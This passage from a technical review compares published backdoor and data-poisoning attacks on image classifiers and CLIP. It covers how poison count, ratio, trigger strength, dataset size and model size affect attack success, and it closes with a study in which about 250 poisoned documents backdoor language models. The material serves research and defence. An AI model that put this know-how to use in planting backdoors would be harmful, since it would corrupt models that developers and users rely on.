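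The comparison puts Turner's attack at a disadvantage, because Souri and colleagues made its normally visible trigger almost transparent to satisfy the bound. The 3.66% therefore shows that the attack fails when its trigger is nearly invisible during training, and does not contradict Turner's own results with 75 or 300 images. The low figure for Saha's attack is expected, because the attack relies on a pretrained network that it did not have here.

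The new class pairs also changed Sleeper Agent's results. Its success rate against VGG11 was 86.60% in this comparison and 75.15% in the main experiment, although the poisoning ratio and the bound were the same.

Most of the defences tested either left the attack largely intact or sharply reduced clean accuracy. Training with added noise, a technique from data privacy, brought attack success down to 13.14%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.31% to 70.00%. Removing images that form unusual clusters inside the network had a similar effect, with 15.17% attack success and 72.38% clean accuracy. Spectral Signatures, a filter that discards images with outlying internal representations, offered a better trade-off. It cut attack success to 37.17% and lowered clean accuracy by about 2.4 points, a loss some users might well accept.

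### Later measurements of the same attack

The original curve starts at 50 images. Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, extended it to fewer images while testing a stronger attack. They wanted better starting images than those in the dataset, so they used a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. They steered it weakly towards images of the target class with well-aligned gradients, applied Sleeper Agent's small changes to the results and kept the most promising ones. The table gives averages over ten trials against a ResNet-18, with a bound of 16/255.

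| Dataset | Poisoned images | Poisoning ratio | Sleeper Agent | With generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0.05% | 13.44% | 35.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.1% | 29.11% | 47.71% |
| ImageNet | 100 | about 0.008% | 3.50% | 14.00% |

The 29.11% for Sleeper Agent with 50 images is close to the original 24.71%, a useful check even though the two research teams overlap. More surprisingly, 100 images gave about 50% success on CIFAR-10 but only 3.5% on ImageNet. Those 100 images make up nearly 8% of an ImageNet class, a per-class ratio at which Sleeper Agent reached 81% on CIFAR-10. So using the same poison count or the same per-class ratio does not give the same success rate on both datasets. The trigger may account for some of the gap, since it covers 6.25% of the pixels in a CIFAR-10 image and 1.79% in an ImageNet image.

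The generated images improve the attack partly by loosening its constraints. The perturbation bound limits the distance from a generated image that already favours the attack, instead of the distance from a real photograph. Human annotators assigned the unperturbed generated images to the intended class 96.8% of the time, compared with 93% for natural CIFAR-10 images. The attacker needs a diffusion model trained on similar data and has to generate many more images than the attack uses.

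He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, worked on the uncertainty about the victim's final weights. Where Sleeper Agent computes the attacker's gradient at the surrogate's weights $\theta$, they compute it at nearby weights where the backdoor works worst. In place of $L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$, they use

$$\max_{\lVert v\rVert \le \rho} L_{\text{adv}}(\theta + v),$$

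where $v$ is a small change to the weights and $\rho$ limits its size. Poisoned images that work for these less favourable weights should also survive the differences between one training run and another.

With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a ResNet-18 as the victim, this raised success from 90.9% to 98.1% at a bound of 16/255, and from 31.5% to 49.3% at 8/255. The two Sleeper Agent figures are within about six points of the original ones. The gain was small against unfamiliar network designs, with success rising from 30.2% to 37.6% on MobileNetV2 and from 24.7% to 26.3% on a pretrained vision transformer.

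He and colleagues also tested CIFAR-100, which has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but only 500 in each of its 100 classes. Poisoning 1% of the training set therefore means altering every image in the target class. At that ratio, Sleeper Agent succeeded 58.3% of the time and the improved version 72.4%.

Other teams have had less success with Sleeper Agent. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) describes 24 poisoned CIFAR-10 datasets made with the official code and its default settings. The mean success rate was 49.1% ± 38.3 points against a ResNet-32, a different network from the one in the original curve. The ±38.3 is almost certainly a standard deviation, although the paper labels it a standard error, because the standard error of a percentage averaged over 24 runs cannot be much above ten points. A standard deviation of that size also fits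 the large differences between class pairs in the original study.

The researchers then trained the same kind of network on the same poisoned datasets, but with their own training settings. Attack success fell to 4.5% without any defence, barely above the 3.0% they measured for models trained only on clean data. The poisoning ratio was unchanged, and clean accuracy was 89–90% in both cases.

*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly wide range of results for Sleeper Agent. With 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and the published settings, the attack success rate was 61.3%. With 20 images and a tighter perturbation bound of 10/255, it was 0.70%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the attack never succeeded with 520 poisoned images, or 40% of the target class, although the original study reported 44% success on the full dataset with about the same share of a class poisoned.

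Two features of the test could explain the zero. Yang and colleagues used a single pair of classes in these comparisons, and some pairs are known to fail. They also say they matched the trigger's strength at test time to the perturbation allowed during training. If they did this for Sleeper Agent, its trigger was far fainter than the solid patch Souri and colleagues designed the attack to use.

Results from their own attack suggest that hiding the trigger takes more poisoned images. The attack adds a faint checkerboard pattern to correctly labelled training images and uses the same pattern as the trigger. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, it succeeded on 95.72% of triggered images from all the non-target classes, and with a single poisoned image, on 74.41%. Sleeper Agent, which hides the trigger, needed about 250 poisoned images and a looser perturbation bound to reach a similar rate on one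 source class.

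## How dataset size, model size and training method change the result

### A fixed ratio in a growing dataset

Most of the CIFAR-10 measurements above use all 50,000 training images. When dataset size is fixed, the number of poisoned images and the poisoning ratio rise together, so either could explain the increase in attack success. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the ratio at 1% and increased the training set from 500 images to 50,000. The table gives the share of successful trials.

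| Training images | Poisoned images | Turner's clean-label attack | Saha's hidden-trigger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 5.88% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4.08% | 35% |
| 2,500 | 25 | 2% | 43% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 9.80% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3.92% | 55% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 4% | 56% |
| 30,000 | 300 | 30% | 59% |
| 40,000 | 400 | 68% | 62% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 92% | 53% |

The standard errors are about seven percentage points for Turner's attack and five for Saha's, so the drop from 62% to 53% in the last row could be chance. The rise in Turner's column could not be chance, since success stayed below 10% up to 200 poisoned images and then climbed to 92%, while the poisoning ratio stayed the same. The per-class ratio also stayed constant, at 10%, provided the smaller training sets kept the classes equal in size.

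Schwarzschild and colleagues limited how far the patch could change each pixel, which makes the trigger faint. The attack starts to work at a number of poisoned images close to what Turner and colleagues found with their own faint triggers, which failed with 75 poisoned images and worked with 300 in the full dataset of 50,000.

In the same experiment, the success rate of one attack without a trigger rose from 46% to 78% as the dataset grew, while that of another fell from 100% to 26%. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that attacks tested on datasets of different sizes cannot be compared by the percentage of data poisoned.

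The poison count may not fully explain Turner's rise, because small training sets also produce weaker models. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images reached about 60% clean accuracy, compared with 95% on the full set. This smaller-data model still classified 99% of its training images correctly, so it had largely memorised them. A network that can memorise 25 poisoned images individually may rely little on the trigger they share. The amount of training also changed with dataset size. With the 100 passes and batches of 128 images listed for Turner's attack, 500 images give about 400 weight updates and 50,000 give about 39,000.

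Saha's attack avoids much of this problem. The victim started from a network already trained on CIFAR-10 and retrained only its last layer, so the model could recognise the ten classes even when the poisoned dataset was tiny. That probably explains why five poisoned images gave 26% success. Using a hundred times as many only about doubled the success rate.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also ran both attacks under identical conditions, using a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 and retraining only the last layer on CIFAR-10. They again held the ratio at 1%. Turner's attack succeeded between 1% and 5% of the time and Saha's between 1% and 10%, with no clear trend in either. When they kept the dataset at 2,500 images and raised the number of poisoned images to 250, which is every image in a class, Turner's attack still succeeded only 1% of the time and Saha's 10%. Both attacks barely work in this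 setting at any count, so the test cannot separate the effect of the count from that of the ratio.

### Changing the training at a fixed count

The 92% result also depends on how the victim trains. In a separate set of 100 trials with 500 poisoned images, Schwarzschild and colleagues measured an 86% success rate for Turner's attack, which is within sampling error of the 92%. They then changed one part of the set-up at a time, and made the same changes for Saha's attack with 800 poisoned images.

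| Set-up | Turner's attack | Saha's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 86% | 69% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 80% | 18% |
| Perturbation bound of 8/255 | 10% | 59% |
| Standard augmentation and normalised pixel values | 1% | 11% |
| Network pretrained on CIFAR-100 | 2% | 25% |

Augmentation removed almost all of the attack's success, even though all the poisoned images stayed in the training set. Turner and colleagues had seen the same effect with their one-corner trigger. The retest also used a single patch, in the lower right corner, so its 1% result doesn't show how their four-corner version would perform.

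The tighter bound reduced the success of Turner's attack far more than Saha's, perhaps because it also weakens the trigger, which Saha's training images do not contain. The patch's pattern also had a large effect. When Schwarzschild and colleagues gave Turner's attack the pattern from Saha's, shrunk to the same 3-by-3 size, success fell from 86% to 2%. Enlarging the original patch to 5 by 5 pixels raised success to 97%.

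A victim can also weaken a backdoor by training the model further on clean images. Truong and colleagues did this with a separate clean set a quarter the size of the poisoned one. Attack success fell sharply and clean accuracy did not fall, although a NASNet model still misclassified almost 20% of images with a square trigger. They also tried four forms of regularisation, which restricts what a network can learn. Regularisation usually lowered attack success, but some forms had no effect or raised it slightly.

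### A fixed count in a growing dataset

The opposite experiment adds clean data while keeping the number of poisoned images fixed. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) did this with CLIP, a type of model that learns from images and their captions. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another does the same for each caption. Training moves the embeddings of an image and its caption closer together and moves those of mismatched pairs farther apart.

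The trained model can classify images without any labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and the model picks the description whose embedding is closest to the image's. To plant a backdoor, Carlini and Terzis added a small patch to various images and paired them with captions about the target class. They varied the captions because, with only one, the text network could reduce the penalty by changing how it represents that caption, leaving the image network unaffected.

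Poisoning 300 of 3 million captioned training images (0.01%) fooled the zero-shot CLIP classifier about half the time. Carlini and Terzis contrast this with the roughly 1% that earlier clean-label attacks needed. However, their attack uses wrong captions, so BadNets, which uses wrong labels, is a closer comparison. Turner's reproduction of BadNets used 75 poisoned images, so the CLIP attack needed four times as many images but one-fifteenth the ratio.

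A success rate requires many trained models, and the first set of experiments took about 10,000 hours of graphics-processor time. For the scaling tests, Carlini and Terzis therefore used a similarity score that needs fewer models. It measures how much more alike images become when they carry the trigger:

$$z = \frac{\text{mean similarity of triggered pairs} - \text{mean similarity of clean pairs}}{\text{standard deviation of similarity among clean pairs}}.$$

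The paper's printed formula divides by the variance, but its reported scores match division by the standard deviation. In one model poisoned at 0.01%, two random clean images had a similarity of about 0.1, and two triggered images had a similarity of 0.78, which is five standard deviations higher. The table combines the paper's description of the scaling results with the corresponding ratios.

| Image-caption pairs | Ratio with 75 poisoned | Score | Ratio with 300 poisoned | Score |
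|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.15% | High | 0.6% | High |
| 1 million | 0.0075% | High | 0.03% | High |
| 2 million | 0.0038% | Lower | 0.015% | High |
| 3 million | 0.0025% | Lower | 0.01% | High |

With 300 poisoned images, cutting the poisoning ratio sixtyfold made no visible difference to attack success. One likely reason is that clean images do not contain the patch, so adding more of them does little to weaken the learned link between the patch and the target label. Each model also trained for 30 passes through its data, so it trained on every poisoned image 30 times regardless of dataset size.

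The results do not prove that a fixed number of poisoned images is always enough. The score was high at every ratio of 0.0075% or more and lower at every ratio below 0.004%, so a minimum ratio between those values would fit the table equally well. If there is such a minimum, an attack with 300 poisoned images should begin to fail in a dataset of between 4 and 8 million pairs, which is larger than any in the scaling test.

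The score measures how closely triggered images resemble one another, and a high score does not guarantee that the model puts them in the target class. At 3 million pairs, a score of about five corresponded to a success rate of only about 50%, and the same score could correspond to a quite different success rate at 50,000 pairs. A CLIP model trained on 50,000 pairs is also likely to be a poor classifier, so the problem of weak models remains.

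Carlini and Terzis also tested a related attack that targets one particular image and needs no trigger. It succeeded 40% of the time with three poisoned images among 3 million pairs, and 20% of the time with 15 among 15 million. The poisoning ratio was the same, but the attack succeeded half as often with five times as many poisoned images. The two datasets have different contents, but the result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule based only on the number of poisoned images.

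The number of poisoned images required also depends on the patch. With 75 poisoned images, Carlini and Terzis got a score of 2.5 when the patch was always in the same corner and nearly zero when its position varied. Above 300 images, random positions worked far better. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) treats a poisoning ratio of 0.01% as sufficient for a patch, but its experiments on other triggers began with a separate search for the lowest ratio that worked.

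A poisoning ratio of 0.01% is plausible for data from the web. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for the ten CIFAR-10 classes and found that the largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. They point out that 10% of one class in a 1,000-class dataset is 0.01% of the whole.

### What theory predicts about the required count

Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, derived limits on a poisoned model's error for problems with two classes. The attacker adds the same trigger to a share $\rho$ of the training inputs and relabels them. If the model's average error on this mixture is $r_{\text{mix}}$, its error on triggered inputs cannot be much more than $r_{\text{mix}}/\rho$, because triggered inputs make up a share $\rho$ of the mixture. The full bound is

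$$r_{\text{trigger}} \le \frac{r_{\text{mix}}}{\rho} + C\left(\frac{h}{\rho}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $C$ and $\alpha$ depend on how one measures error. The quantity $h$ is the probability that a clean input lies far from its class average in the direction of the trigger, with "far" meaning at least a quarter of the trigger's length. It is close to zero for a strong trigger, or for one that uses pixels which hardly vary in clean images, such as the dark corners of MNIST digits.

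Writing the ratio as $M/N$ connects the bound to the experiments. Suppose $h$ is zero and the average error shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\gamma}$ as the dataset grows. The bound is then proportional to

$$\frac{N^{1-\gamma}}{M}.$$

If $\gamma$ is 1, a fixed number of poisoned images keeps the bound constant at any dataset size. If $\gamma$ is 1/2, an attacker needs 10 times as many poisoned images for a dataset 100 times larger, so the count rises while the ratio falls. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, the attacker needs a nearly fixed ratio. Whether the count or the ratio matters more may therefore depend on how quickly the model learns from additional data.

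The bound is an upper limit on the error, so a real attack may need fewer poisoned images than it implies. Wang and colleagues do not settle when an attack can succeed as the poisoning ratio approaches zero, but they suspect that it depends on both the data and the learning algorithm.

Their experiments do confirm the importance of trigger strength. In tests of BadNets on CIFAR-10 with a 3-by-3 patch and a constant ratio of 5%, raising the patch's pixel value from 1 to 30, on a scale of 0 to 255, increased attack success from 51% to 99%. Peinemann and colleagues describe an earlier proof that a strong trigger makes up for a small ratio. The proof covers normally distributed data and kernel smoothing, a method that predicts from weighted averages of nearby examples.

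### Model size

Carlini and Terzis also varied the size of their model, training eight models at each size, and found larger ones easier to backdoor. None of the models with 1 million parameters, or adjustable weights, learned the backdoor. Some with 5 million did, and similarity scores at that size ranged from 0.3 to 5.4. All eight with 30 million learned it, with scores between 5.1 and 5.9. The samples are small, but the difference between none and all eight is too large to be chance.

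*Attack of the Tails* (2020) reports an effect in the same direction in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Narrower networks were harder to backdoor but also worse at their main task, so a defender who chose a small model for safety would give up some accuracy.

Backdoors can succeed in models with fewer than one million parameters. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* includes logistic regression on MNIST, a model that needs fewer than 8,000 weights to classify raw digit images. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the backdoor succeeded 98.6% of the time. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, BadNets succeeded 100% of the time on traffic signs against WRN-16-1, a convolutional network with about 200,000 weights.

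That study also provides direct evidence that a backdoor can be simpler to learn than the classification task. The researchers attached a two-layer branch to a deeper network and trained both on poisoned CIFAR-10 data. Early in training, the branch had higher attack success and lower clean accuracy than the deeper network. Recognising a repeated patch takes fewer neurons than recognising a dog. Backdoors may have failed in the smallest CLIP models because matching images to captions was too hard for those models, which would leave little learned matching for a backdoor in the image network to exploit.

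Comparisons between standard image classifiers are harder to interpret because the designs differ in more than size. Abad and colleagues found VGG-19 the easiest of four networks to backdoor, especially at a poisoning ratio of 0.5%, and AlexNet the hardest. They attribute this to VGG's greater capacity, but AlexNet had far more trainable weights than the other three networks, which kept most of their pretrained weights fixed. Abad and colleagues accept that capacity cannot be the whole reason and suggest that AlexNet's dropout layers, which randomly switch off neurons during training, may also play a part.

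Truong and colleagues also found mixed results for model size. NASNet-Mobile, the smallest of their three networks, was by far the most resistant to backdoors on flower photographs. But on CIFAR-10, the full-size NASNet was about as resistant as the mobile version, and both were slightly more resistant than ResNet-50, which is much smaller than the full-size NASNet.

Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of square patches, allow a cleaner comparison because they come in several sizes of the same design. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* covers BadNets attacks on three of them, all with 12 layers but of different widths. A poisoning ratio of 1% failed on the two smaller models, and the researchers raised it to 10%. This result supports the size effect but not the CLIP thresholds, since the 1% attack failed on the middle model, which has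 about 22 million parameters. That attack also used far more poisoned images, as 1% of the full ImageNet training set is more than 12,000 images. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained models, so the backdoor had to displace features the models had already learned.

Other transformer results show the opposite effect or none. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025), which studies backdoors in models made by merging others, found the large ViT-L/14 harder to attack than the smaller ViT-B/32. The researchers suspect this is because their 22-by-22-pixel trigger fits inside one of the 32-by-32-pixel patches that ViT-B/32 cuts images into, but not inside the 14-by-14-pixel patches of ViT-L/14. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) reports 100% success on all four CLIP image networks it covers, including ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, so its results cannot show whether one is easier to attack than another.

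Vision transformers do not seem to be safer than convolutional networks. In *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (2022), they were at least as vulnerable, and slightly more so to BadNets. But a trigger computed for one type of network may work less well on the other. *IU* (2026) describes a nearly invisible trigger, made with a convolutional network, that transferred well to other convolutional networks but only partly to a vision transformer. On the transformer, it succeeded 75.4% of the time at a poisoning ratio of 0.62%.

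*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a close parallel in language models, with model and dataset size varied together. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were not, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. This result may not hold for image classifiers, because a poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, or word fragments, and gave the model many predictions to learn from, whereas a poisoned image has a single label. Even the smallest language model was also 20 times the size of the largest CLIP model in the scaling test, so the study cannot show what happens when a model is barely large enough for its task.
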